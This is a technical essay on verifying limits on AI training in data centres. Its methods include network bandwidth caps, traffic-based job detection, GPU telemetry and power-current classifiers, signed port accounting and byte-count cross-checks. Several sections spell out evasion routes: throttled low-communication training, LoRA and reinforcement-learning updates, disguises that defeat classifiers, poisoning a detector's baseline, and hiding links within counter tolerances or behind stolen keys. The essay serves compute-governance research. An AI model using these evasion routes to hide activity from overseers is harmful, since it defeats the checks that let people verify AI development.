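Several current products have some of the necessary circuits. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts only its PCIe traffic, while Blackwell and Vera Rubin can also encrypt NVLink. Network cards would have to encrypt the traffic between racks, and Petrie and Aarne note that encryption circuits are common in modern cards, which run at up to 800 Gb/s.

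None of these products gives an outside verifier control of the keys. NVIDIA's confidential mode protects a customer's data from the company that runs the hardware. The protected group is whichever chips the customer's virtual machine contains. An operator that trains its own models is its own customer, so it could include any compatible chip in the group, declared or not.

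## What network traffic reveals about the computation

A map of the cables shows which chips could work together. A verifier can study the traffic to learn what the chips do. Switches already measure this traffic to help operators find faults. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) lists port statistics and packet samples among the data that operators can collect from the network.

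| Switch record | What a verifier learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes and packets on each port | How much data each device sent and received | Which job the data belonged to |
| Addresses in sampled packets | Which endpoints exchange data, and roughly how much | Brief exchanges that the sample missed |
| Repeated counter readings | Whether traffic is steady, occasional or periodic | Anything shorter than the time between readings |

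None of these records counts arithmetic operations or identifies the model or its training data. They also omit any work that stays inside one server or rack.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s, all of which a single project used to develop a medical language model. In one job on 64 servers, each network card's traffic peaked at about 22.6 gigabytes per second, while each chip averaged 502 gigabytes per second over NVLink, which connects chips within a server. An observer at the switches between servers would therefore have seen only a small part of the data that the chips exchanged.

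About 77% of the project's jobs ran on a single server, but these jobs used only 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more servers used 73%. A verifier with access only to the switches would have missed most of the jobs but little of the computing. However, an operator trying to hide work might divide it differently, and even one server can do substantial work. In a benchmark run that nobody has independently verified, eight GPUs in one server fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in 28 minutes.

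Even traffic that reaches a switch can be hard to assign to a job. Konishi and colleagues could not divide their switches' byte counts among jobs. Around the peak of one 32-server job, total traffic between servers and leaf switches varied from 255 to 627 gigabytes per second within a few seconds, partly because another job was using the same switches.

### Why training and inference differ

Copies of a model in training have to combine their gradients at every step. During inference, when the model serves users, each copy answers questions independently of the others.

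Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the network traffic of training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient is 1.34 terabytes. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much every 10 seconds, its combined traffic averages about 270 gigabytes per second. For inference, they assume a group of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At two bytes per token, the group's traffic is about 1.4 megabytes per second. By these estimates, training needs over 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

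This comparison covers only traffic between copies. If a copy spans several servers, the switches between those servers carry heavy traffic during inference as well as training. The verifier therefore has to measure traffic at the boundary of a group of servers just large enough to hold one copy, so it needs to know the network topology before it can interpret the traffic.

### The July 2026 experiment

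Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this difference on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Aaron Scher, who supervised the project, had co-written *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which proposed limiting traffic to about 1 megabit per second.

The two ordinary training runs fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model. Each GPU stored only part of the model, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients throughout each step. The inference tests produced text, images and short videos. A final training run used DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes.

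| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text from Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Images from Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Five-second videos from Wan2.2 | Less than for images, with longer gaps |
| DiLoCo training of Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Ordinary training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference, which agrees well with the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, eight times the earlier proposal of 1 megabit per second. All the inference tests stayed below this limit once the model had loaded.

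Image generation came close to the limit, though, at only one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to requests, one request per second would exceed the limit. A busy service would need a higher limit, and the operator has an incentive to overstate its needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher limit if it can demonstrate unusual requirements.

Loading a model caused a false alarm. One proposed alarm goes off when more than 2 gigabytes pass between the servers in an hour, but a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is 70 times the hourly limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting rare bursts or sending each model through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check the model first. They also note that loading moves data in one direction, unlike ordinary training. A switch can measure this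 because it counts incoming and outgoing bytes separately.

The experiment's data came from a program on each server, not from switches. The program recorded the server's counters every 15 seconds, and the charts show five-minute averages. The operator could easily falsify these readings, because its own machines collect and report them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the drawbacks of their prototype and suggest that hardware attestation could make the reports more credible. An attested switch could supply the same byte counts from outside the server. The prototype also monitored only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe connections, so it would have missed data on a management network.

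The experiment was also much smaller than a commercial cluster, with only four GPUs and fairly small models. Its servers had neither NVLink nor InfiniBand, and production inference often spreads one model over many servers. The experiment supports the basic claim that training needs far more traffic between copies of a model than inference does, but it can't establish a limit for a frontier data centre.

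### Low-communication training

The experiment tested evasion with a DiLoCo run, in which the two servers averaged their changes only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still far exceeded inference traffic, and the alarm detected them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the alarm went off, but this is only partly reassuring because the operator did not try to spread the bursts out. They do not report throttling the DiLoCo run to 1 megabyte per second. Sending its 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours at that rate, or 50 hours at 2 gigabytes per hour. The ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 1.4 hours to send at its usual 2 gigabytes per second, but nearly four months at 1 megabyte per second. That limit would therefore have made ordinary training impractical but only slowed the DiLoCo run, perhaps by a factor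 of 20.

For larger models, the limit is much harder to evade. The average traffic a group needs in each direction is roughly

rate = G / (H × t)

G is the size of one exchange in bytes, H is the number of steps between exchanges, and t is the length of a step in seconds. For Llama 3.1 405B, with an 810-gigabyte gradient and 6.2-second steps, an exchange every 500 steps gives

810 GB / (500 × 6.2 s) ≈ 260 MB/s

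To stay below 1 megabyte per second, the groups could exchange updates only once every 131,000 steps, or about every nine days. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 would shorten the interval to just over two days. An 8-billion-parameter model could exchange updates every 4.4 hours without compression, or about every hour with it. A fixed limit therefore restricts large models much more than small ones, which suits a rule about frontier training. But the limit weakens if groups can produce a good model with less frequent exchanges, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that advances in distributed training could let operators stay under it.

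An operator could also accept the delay and train for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't consider this a major concern because they expect a reasonable limit to slow training by a factor of around 100.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes combining a looser bandwidth limit with random routing. Each rack of 72 GPUs could send and receive up to 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, averaged over a minute. A router would assign incoming requests to racks at random, so a rack could not choose which other rack received its data. An operator who split a model across racks would have to send the same data many times before it reached the right rack.

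The design's target is a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of a current frontier model. Training it would take about 480 terabytes of memory, and the GPUs in a rack have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. DiLoCo normally requires each group to hold a full copy of the model, so a group would need about 36 racks, and the cap would apply to every exchange within the group. Lucid Computing estimates that such training would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual, and probably over 1,000 times.

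An AI model generated these estimates, and Lucid Computing has not yet built or tested the design. The estimates also depend on who assigns racks to routers. An operator who made the assignments could defeat the random routing by putting all the racks that hold the same part of the model behind one router, and the penalty could then fall to about 25. The company therefore wants an auditor to control the assignments and reshuffle them regularly.

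The design does not cover training that fits inside one rack. Lucid Computing expects the cap and the router to keep such a run from spreading efficiently to other racks, but that may be optimistic for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training it takes about 3.2 terabytes of memory, under the same assumption of eight bytes per parameter, so each rack could hold a full copy. An 810-gigabyte update would take 1.8 hours to send at 125 megabytes per second. Random routing would be less of an obstacle because every rack needs the same averaged update. The racks would probably run thousands of steps between exchanges, compared with DiLoCo's usual 100 to 500, and the resulting model's quality is uncertain.

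### Reinforcement learning and small updates

In low-communication training, every group of chips still sends gradients or similar updates. Reinforcement learning, now a standard way to improve a language model after its initial training, can work with much less of this traffic. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the computing.

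An operator could train a model on one group of chips while a hundred other groups generate answers for it to train on. Those groups would send text to the training group at rates typical of inference and occasionally receive the model's new parameters, a one-way transfer that resembles loading a model. Their traffic would look much like that of a service that updates its model often, even though they were contributing to training.

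The limit would still slow the transfer of new parameters. At 1 megabyte per second, transferring the 810 gigabytes of parameters in Llama 3.1 405B takes about nine days. If the verifier allows a fast transfer every 48 hours for loading models, the operator could use that transfer to distribute the new parameters.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the transfers smaller because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. If these amount to 1% of the model's parameters, an update to the 405-billion-parameter model is 8.1 gigabytes and can pass through the limit of 1 megabyte per second in about 2.3 hours. Without an exemption, the operator could refresh every group about ten times a day.

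Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their method may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, and leave both for future study. Lucid Computing likewise excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a single rack. A bandwidth limit can therefore provide good evidence that nobody is training a very large model from scratch across many groups of chips, but much weaker evidence that nobody is improving an existing model.

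### Finding jobs in the traffic

Traffic can also show which chips work on the same job. This helps when customers share a cluster, since the physical map can't separate their jobs.

Chips that train together exchange data in a regular rhythm. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba uses this rhythm to find network faults in a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. Alibaba can't look inside its customers' training programs to see which connections a job needs. Its system instead measures traffic at the network cards, where bursts recur in each round of training, typically about every 30 seconds. It infers from these patterns which endpoints exchange data, then sends test messages along the paths between them. The system handles about 2,000 training jobs at a time.

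In six months, the system found 4,816 network failures. Of the failures it reported, 98.2% were real, and it found 99.3% of the real ones. Those figures measure failure detection, not how accurately the system groups endpoints into jobs. Frequent grouping errors would probably have caused it to miss more failures, but a verifier would want a direct test in which the correct groups are known.

A leaf switch counts the same bytes as the network card on the other end of the cable, so the method should also work on switches if they take readings often enough. With 30-second rounds, a reading every 15 seconds gives only two per round, too few to follow the bursts. Konishi and colleagues read their cards' counters about once a minute and warn that this smooths out short peaks.

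The customers in Liu and colleagues' study had no reason to disguise their traffic. An operator who wanted to hide a large job could delay some exchanges or fill the gaps between bursts with meaningless data. But filling the gaps increases total traffic, which makes it easier to catch with a bandwidth limit. Sending the data slowly and evenly would avoid the bursts and stay under the limit, but it would slow training.

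Server records could identify which job a flow belongs to. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* combines switch data with logs from NCCL, the NVIDIA software library that manages exchanges between chips. The logs link each flow to an application. But they come from software on the operator's servers, so an outside verifier would need attestation of that software before relying on them.

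Telling one model from another is harder. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a bandwidth limit can't do it. Packet timing may offer some clues, even when the traffic is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) compares the packets that ten language models sent to users in response to the same prompt, and studies whether an eavesdropper could identify the model from them. These packets travel between the data centre and its users, so a verifier would have to monitor the front-end network. Identifying models this way might also reveal something about users' requests, which makes it harder to justify than counting bytes.

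### What a chip could add

Standard GPU attestation doesn't identify the workload either. For a fair comparison with traffic monitoring, a chip would have to report measurements of its activity in addition to its identity and firmware.

Most of the measurements already exist. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings per second from NVIDIA GPUs: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They used readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models to build a classifier that estimates whether a chip is training a model.

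The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It works partly because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and therefore more energy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips running inference would produce about 300 false alarms in every 30-second window, so a verifier would have to combine results over time or across chips before investigating.

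Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat the classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the hardest tests, the evader had a copy of an earlier classifier. One tactic was to run that copy during training and switch to other work whenever it estimated at least a 30% probability of training. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on other disguises, it detected 43% to 87% of the runs in these tests. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, including on eight-GPU servers. The traffic between those GPUs doesn't have to pass through a leaf switch.

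These results assume that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator controls the software that reads the counters. That software could invent values or replay a recording of permitted work, and improving the classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari call for protections much like those a signed port list would need: a path to the counters that the operator can't alter, a hardware key that signs the readings together with a nonce, and secure boot for the monitoring program and the classifier.

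*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) addresses cases in which the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. It uses timing and memory measurements to look for signs of activity without relying on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 instead of relying on the chip's counters. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. It relied heavily on the brief dip in power when training updates the model's parameters. LoRA training hidden among inference was the hardest case, with detection rates of 48% to 88% across the 17 models tested. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised these rates to at least 98%. The four disguises they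 tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

A verifier may not know in advance every way to disguise prohibited training. So Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method detected at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a typical delay of three seconds.

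The recording of permitted work is a weak point because the operator runs the chip while the verifier records it. Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training (90 seconds) into the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in one disguised run and raised no alarm on the permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem. The study used a single GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, so its results may not carry over to large clusters.

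Chip counters and current probes can detect training that runs within a single server, such as the 28-minute fine-tuning run, but the verifier needs protected counters or a probe for every chip. In the example cluster, that means 10,000 data sources instead of about 210.

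## Checking switch reports and chip reports against each other

A verifier with reports from both switches and chips can compare them, which may reveal an error or omission in one of them. NVIDIA already supplies a tool that does this for a single server with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitch chips.

### NVIDIA's topology check

The tool is for Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains that this mode treats the NVLink connections as trusted, while the ordinary confidential mode does not. It therefore matters which devices are connected, because a device on the NVLink network could receive unencrypted data.

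NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how the current version works:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and NVSwitch chips and checks that each one is in the right mode.
2. It collects signed evidence from the GPUs, or loads a file of evidence that the user supplies.
3. It checks the GPU evidence, either on the server or through NVIDIA's remote attestation service.
4. If the GPUs pass, it collects and checks evidence from the switch chips in the same way.
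5. If the switch chips pass, it checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
6. It marks the GPUs as ready for use and shows the result of each check.

The fifth step can expose a trick that signature checks miss. Suppose an operator owns two identical servers and submits GPU reports from one and switch reports from the other. All twelve devices are genuine and run approved firmware, but the GPUs aren't connected to those switches.

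NVIDIA's description of the procedure doesn't specify how the tool compares the reports. The optional topology entries in its claims would allow two tests: whether all eight GPUs list the same four switch chips, using the identifiers those chips report for themselves, and whether all four switch chips list the same eight GPUs.

The second test is less direct because NVIDIA's format has no matching connection identifier for the GPU itself, only a general device identifier. Counting GPUs can make up for this. If eight different GPUs list a switch chip, and that switch chip lists exactly eight GPUs, its list can't include any other GPU, provided all the reports are accurate.

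These tests identify devices, not individual links. According to NVIDIA, each GPU in an H100 server has four NVLink connections to each of two switch chips and five to each of the other two, 18 in all. The claims contain no port numbers, so if one of the five links failed, the switch chip could still appear on the GPU's list because of the other four. This hardly matters inside the server, where the manufacturer has fixed the wiring and NVLink can't connect one eight-GPU board to another. But in a network of removable cables, a single unlisted link could lead to another cluster.

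The timing of the reports would matter more there too. The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* uses one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switch chips, so the two sets of evidence come from different moments. The current version can also check saved files from both device types under a single nonce. An outside verifier could therefore choose the nonce, have the operator collect the files, and check them on its own computer.

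The tool's built-in rules are fixed, but NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains that users of the underlying software can write their own acceptance policy, which receives the GPU and switch claims in one list. A verifier could use such a policy to make its own comparison if the optional topology entries are present.

Even so, the check covers only the inside of a single server. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, all 1,250 servers could pass it, and the results would not cover any of the links between them.

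### Matching both ends of every link

To extend the comparison to a whole cluster, each device would need to sign a list with one entry for every data port:

(own port, partner's identity, partner's port)

An unused port would get an entry marking it as unused. Some of this information already exists in unsigned form. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes how ESXi, a program that runs virtual machines, queries each GPU at startup to find which NVLink ports are active and what they connect to. Google's server-management code uses a table in which each row lists the device and port at each end of one link. In the scale-out network, a chip without its own network ports would depend on its network card for this information.

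The verifier would then proceed as follows.

1. It sends every declared device the same nonce and sets a short deadline.
2. Each device reads its ports and signs the list together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and looks for the reverse of every entry. If chip 17 lists its port 1 as connected to port 40 of switch 3, then switch 3 should list its port 40 as connected to port 1 of chip 17.
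4. It accepts the links that both ends report and sorts the remaining entries for investigation.

The matching takes little computing power. The eight-plane network described earlier has about 2.1 million links, which produce 4.2 million entries. An ordinary computer could probably match these entries in under a minute. Investigating each unmatched entry takes much more work because it can have several causes.

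| Result | Likely harmless causes | Suspicious causes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch only: a switch lists a link that the other device doesn't confirm | The other device failed before answering, or is a storage server that can't attest | The other device is an undeclared chip, or a declared chip with altered firmware |
| Chip only: a chip lists a link that the other device doesn't confirm | The other device is an old switch that can't attest, or one that is restarting | The operator has withheld the switch's report or altered its firmware |
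| Contradictory: both devices report, but their entries disagree | A technician moved a cable between the two readings, or the suppliers number ports differently | One device is using another's identity, or the operator passed a challenge to a device elsewhere |

A direct cable between two declared chips produces two matching entries, so the verifier can accept the link although no switch has reported it.

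Matching the reports makes it harder to hide links between declared devices, because the operator has to falsify the reports from both ends. The two reports are less independent than they look if both devices rely on the same manufacturer's keys. Matching gives much less protection against undeclared chips, which send no reports, so the operator only has to falsify the report of the device each chip plugs into. If a compromised leaf switch lists 72 occupied ports as empty, no other report contradicts it.

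Matching also removes much of the advantage of attesting switches. In the example cluster, the verifier would need reports from the 10,000 network cards on the training network as well as from the 210 switches. But the verifier could find connections that the switches can't report, and in some circumstances it could rule out any connection to undeclared devices.

### What port accounting can prove

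Port accounting can show that no data path leads from the attested devices to any other device. This holds if every data port on the attested devices is either unused or matched with another of those ports.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is such a path through the devices

d₀, d₁, …, dₙ

where d₀ is in S, dₙ is not, and a link joins each device to the next. Let dₖ be the first device on the path that is outside S. The device before it, dₖ₋₁, is in S, and its link to dₖ must use one of its data ports. That port can't be unused, because the path runs through it. It can't be matched either, because the link from a matched port ends at a device in S, while dₖ is outside. The port therefore breaks the rule, so no such path can exist.

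The proof needs no information about devices outside S, so port accounting can help enforce a limit on cluster size, which an incomplete map of the switches can't do. If S contains 10,000 chips and every port is accounted for, those chips can't be working with any others over the network.

A working cluster needs some outside connections, for example to receive training data and serve users. The verifier can list the ports that lead out of S as exceptions. By the same argument, any path out of S must pass through one of those ports, so the verifier can concentrate its bandwidth limits and network taps there.

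The guarantee depends on four assumptions, and the hardest to satisfy is probably that the list of ports is complete. An H100 in an eight-GPU server has a PCIe connection as well as its 18 NVLink connections. PCIe leads to the server's main processor, which can reach the storage network and sometimes other machines. S therefore also has to include the main processor and every network card and management controller that could pass on data. The verifier should take the number of ports from the manufacturer's specifications, because altered firmware could leave some out. An inspector would still have to check that nobody has added a card to the server.

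The firmware also has to report the ports accurately. This matters most for unused ports, which have no device at the other end to confirm the report. The verifier could rely less on the firmware if inspectors sealed the empty sockets and checked the seals on later visits.

Authentication has to cover the data as well as the identities of the devices. Otherwise, an operator could put an undeclared device in the middle of a cable that relays identification messages between the two ends. Both ends would report each other correctly, and their entries would match, but the undeclared device could read and change the data. Encrypted links with an authentication code on every message would prevent this, provided the operator can't obtain the keys.

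Finally, the reports have to be current. Port accounting shows how the network was connected when the devices read their ports, and an operator could move a cable a minute later. The signed log of link changes suggested earlier for switches would cover the time between reports, but port accounting would also require one from the other devices in S.

### An example with 32 chips

An operator declares two separate clusters of 16 chips. Each chip has two built-in network ports and, for simplicity, no other data ports. Each cluster has one managed switch with 32 ports.

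The chips report that all 64 of their ports are in use. The switches confirm connections to 62 of them, 31 on each switch, and each switch lists one empty port. A direct cable connects the other two chip ports, one on chip 16 in the first cluster and one on chip 17 in the second. Both chips list the cable, so their entries match.

| Ports | Number |
|---|---|
| Chip ports matched with switch ports | 62 |
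| Switch ports matched with chip ports | 62 |
| Chip ports matched with each other | 2 |
| Unused switch ports | 2 |
| Total | 128 |

All 128 ports are accounted for, so none of the 32 chips has a data path to an unknown device. But the operator's declaration is false, because the cable connects the two clusters and could carry averaged gradients between them. The switch reports alone would have shown two unconnected clusters.

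The switch reports do contain a clue, because 32 chips with two ports each should take up 64 switch ports, but chips 16 and 17 each appear only once. The verifier could therefore start with the switches and request reports only from those two chips. In a large cluster, this could make most of the chip reports unnecessary.

The shortcut works only if all of a chip's ports normally lead to switches. In a Google TPU cube, most links run directly between chips, so the verifier would need reports from every chip. The shortcut would also miss a cable between two extra network cards, because the expected number of ports wouldn't include the ports on those cards.

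Now suppose the operator puts eight more chips in the same room and connects them to an unmanaged switch that has no cable to the other equipment. None of the 128 ports leads to these chips, so the switch and chip reports don't change and still agree with each other. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only paths out of the attested set. But the room now contains 40 chips, and the eight undeclared ones can train a model together.

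If the operator plugs the unmanaged switch into an empty port on one of the managed switches, that port becomes active without a matching entry. The next round of reports should show this, and if the connection was too brief for that, the log of link changes should. As long as the eight chips stay disconnected from the managed switches, the verifier has to find them by other means, such as inspections or sales records.

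### Comparing byte counts

Port lists show which devices share a link. The devices' traffic counters provide another check, because the number of bytes that one device sends over a link should equal the number that the other receives, apart from losses and differences in timing:

difference = |bytes sent − bytes received| / bytes sent

Suppose a declared chip sends 100 gigabytes through a cable to a switch, but the switch receives 140. The extra 40 gigabytes could come from an undeclared chip that shares the connection through an unmanaged switch. Port lists might miss this if the unmanaged switch forwards identification messages.

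An operator could also keep the counts equal. When chips average their gradients in a ring, each one sends as much data as it receives. An undeclared chip on the cable between the declared chip and the switch could join the ring, receiving 100 gigabytes from the declared chip and sending 100 gigabytes to the switch. The counters would agree even though the data had changed, so the verifier would still need authenticated links.

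Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Google and the Technion tested counter comparisons on a large scale in *CrossCheck* (2026), though for a different purpose. They studied a large cloud provider's wide-area network, which connects distant data centres. A central controller chooses routes through this network based on reports of its layout and the traffic it has to carry. Over five years, incorrect reports caused more than a third of the major outages. The researchers built a system that compares these reports with measurements from the routers.

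They first measured how closely the routers' readings agree in normal operation, using five-minute intervals over two weeks.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a link is up, according to each end | The ends disagreed 0.02% of the time |
| Bytes sent and received on a link | Within 4% for 95% of links |
| All bytes entering and leaving a router | Within 0.21% for 95% of routers |
| Traffic measured on a link and traffic predicted from the controller's data | Within 5.6% for 75% of links |

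Counters at the two ends of a link differ partly because the routers' clocks aren't perfectly synchronised and some packets are lost or still in transit. Other differences are systematic. For example, predicted traffic was consistently 2% below the counters' readings because some routers' counts included packet headers and the predictions didn't. A verifier comparing chips and switches from different suppliers would have to correct for such differences before treating them as evidence.

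Because some of the counters may be wrong, the system combines five estimates of the traffic on each link: the counter reading at each end, the prediction, and one estimate from each router based on the traffic on its other links. It treats estimates within 5% of each other as agreeing and chooses the value with the most support. It settles the most certain link first and uses the result to help estimate the others.

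During four weeks of live operation, the system raised no false alarms and caught the only known case of incorrect data, in which a software bug had doubled all the traffic figures. In simulations, it detected every case in which at least 5% of the total traffic was wrong, and 74% of cases with errors of 2% to 3%. It raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of the counters wrongly read zero. In a smaller simulated network with errors in 30% of the counters, correcting faulty counters cut the share of correct traffic data that the system wrongly rejected from over 90% to less than 2%.

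These results suggest that comparing counters across a large network is practical, but they don't show that a verifier could catch a cheating operator. Krentsel and colleagues were looking for software errors, which tend to affect many links at once. Their system raises an alarm about traffic data when fewer than 71.4% of links match the prediction. About 75% match in normal operation, so nearly 4% of all links would have to stop matching before the alarm went off. In a cluster with 20,000 links, that is about 700 links, but a bridge between two clusters might use only 32.

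The system checks the status of each link by majority vote. Four of the five votes come from the devices at the two ends, which each report whether they detect a signal and whether they can exchange test messages. The fifth vote depends on whether the link appears to carry traffic. A majority vote works well against accidental faults, and it caught every incorrect layout in the provider's records of past outages. But an operator who controlled the firmware at both ends could hide a link by supplying four false votes. A verifier should therefore investigate if even one measurement suggests an undeclared link.

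A verifier that compares the total traffic entering and leaving a switch could miss a port hidden by a compromised switch. The two totals usually agree closely, so the verifier could use counters on the neighbouring devices to look for a surplus or deficit. But chips that average gradients send about as much as they receive, so traffic to and from the hidden chips would largely cancel out. The totals can also differ when nothing is wrong, because some switches in AI clusters add up gradients or copy one message to many chips.

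The permitted difference between counters also determines how much data an operator could hide. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so a 4% tolerance on a fully loaded link could hide 2 gigabytes per second. At that rate, the 810-gigabyte gradient of Llama 3.1 405B would take just under 7 minutes to send. An operator using low-communication training with an exchange every 500 steps, or about every 52 minutes, could hide each exchange within the tolerance of a single link.

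A verifier can use a much smaller tolerance if it compares totals over longer periods. If the two ends read their counters one second apart, their totals for a fully loaded link could differ by 50 gigabytes. That is about 0.3% of the traffic in five minutes but only 0.001% of the traffic in a day. Lost packets and counting differences would still add to the error. Even a tolerance of 0.1% would allow a discrepancy of 4.3 terabytes a day on such a link, enough for five of these gradients.

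Counters also reset when a device restarts. Krentsel and colleagues leave out the intervals in which this happens. That makes sense for finding faults, but a verifier that did the same would give the operator a reason to restart devices often. The verifier could instead require a signed final reading before each planned restart and investigate devices that restart unusually often.

### How to allow for harmless mismatches

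In a large cluster, reports from the two ends of some links will conflict even if the operator follows every rule. A non-blocking two-tier network for 10,000 chips has about 20,000 links. If the reports for each link conflicted 0.02% of the time, as in Krentsel and colleagues' network, about four links would have conflicting reports at any moment. In the eight-plane network with 2.1 million links, about 420 would. The rate could be higher in an AI cluster because its cables often malfunction.

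Reports from different moments add to these mismatches. If L links each change state λ times a day on average, and the verifier reads their two ends g days apart, the expected number of mismatches is roughly

L × λ × g

Suppose each of the 20,000 links changes state once every 100 days. If the verifier reads the switches an hour after the chips, it can expect about eight mismatches from these changes alone. If it reads them ten seconds apart, the changes will usually cause none. A common nonce with a short deadline therefore reduces mismatches as well as the operator's opportunities to cheat.

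Accepting a small percentage of mismatches would be risky. A tolerance of 0.1% would allow mismatches on 20 of the 20,000 links. At 400 Gb/s each, those 20 links could together carry the 810-gigabyte gradient in less than a second, so an operator who found out the tolerance could build a fast bridge without exceeding it.

Limiting how long a mismatch may last would be safer. The verifier could send a second challenge to the affected devices after a minute, which should resolve most mismatches caused by timing. If a mismatch remained, the operator would have a fixed period, perhaps a day, to repair the link or explain the problem. The verifier would also need to keep a history for each port, because an operator could otherwise use a different set of "faulty" links every day.

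A day is still long enough to exchange a lot of data. With authenticated links, the devices could prevent this by blocking ordinary traffic on a port until its partner proves its identity and the two entries match. After a harmless fault, the operator would then lose some bandwidth but wouldn't gain an unmonitored connection. The operator might accept this rule in a multi-plane network, where a chip that loses one link usually keeps most of its bandwidth. In a single-plane network, losing a link could keep a chip out of a training run until someone fixed the cable.

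Replacement parts need a separate rule because a new chip, card or switch has a new identity. The verifier can check the manufacturer's certificate and add the new part to the list, but it must also find out what happened to the old one. Otherwise, an operator could report working chips as broken, replace them, and use the old ones in an undeclared cluster. The verifier could require the operator to keep broken parts for inspection or have an inspector witness their destruction. If 5% of the chips in the example cluster failed each year, inspectors would have to account for 500 old chips a year.

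## Whom the verifier still has to trust

Comparing a switch's report with a chip's exposes a false entry only if the operator can falsify one report but not the other. The two reports may not be independent evidence, because the same company makes both devices in many AI clusters and the operator always has physical control of both.

A small calculation shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance of finding a way to falsify chip reports and a separate 5% chance of finding one for switch reports. It can then falsify both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now add a 1% chance of a single flaw that breaks both. If c is the chance of the shared flaw and p the chance of breaking each kind of report separately, the probability becomes

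P(both false) = c + (1 − c) × p²

or about 1.25%, five times as high. A third report, from the network card, would reduce the original 0.25% to about 0.01%. With the shared flaw, no number of extra reports can bring the total below 1%.

### One company's keys and firmware

An operator can buy a cluster's main components from NVIDIA alone, since it sells AI chips, NVLink switches, InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, and network cards. NVIDIA also certifies the devices' keys, publishes the reference values for their firmware, and runs the remote service that checks GPU evidence. In a cluster built from these components, a verifier who compares the chips with the switches relies on NVIDIA for both.

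The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key can sign. An operator with the key of a single switch can impersonate that switch. An operator with the key that issues certificates for a product line can fake any number of devices of that type, and one with the root key above all the product lines can fake chips, switches and cards.

A stolen root key would defeat even port accounting. An operator could connect a declared chip to an undeclared cluster and use the key to make the machine at the other end of the cable sign as a genuine switch. The chip and the fake switch would list each other, and the switch would report its remaining ports as unused, so the verifier would find every port accounted for and every signature valid.

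A firmware flaw can have a similar effect without any theft. If chips and switches share the code that measures firmware at start-up, one exploit may work on both. The verifier would not notice, because the flawed version is on its list of approved firmware. The manufacturer can usually fix a known flaw by issuing a new version, and the verifier can then reject the old one, but nobody can update code in read-only memory.

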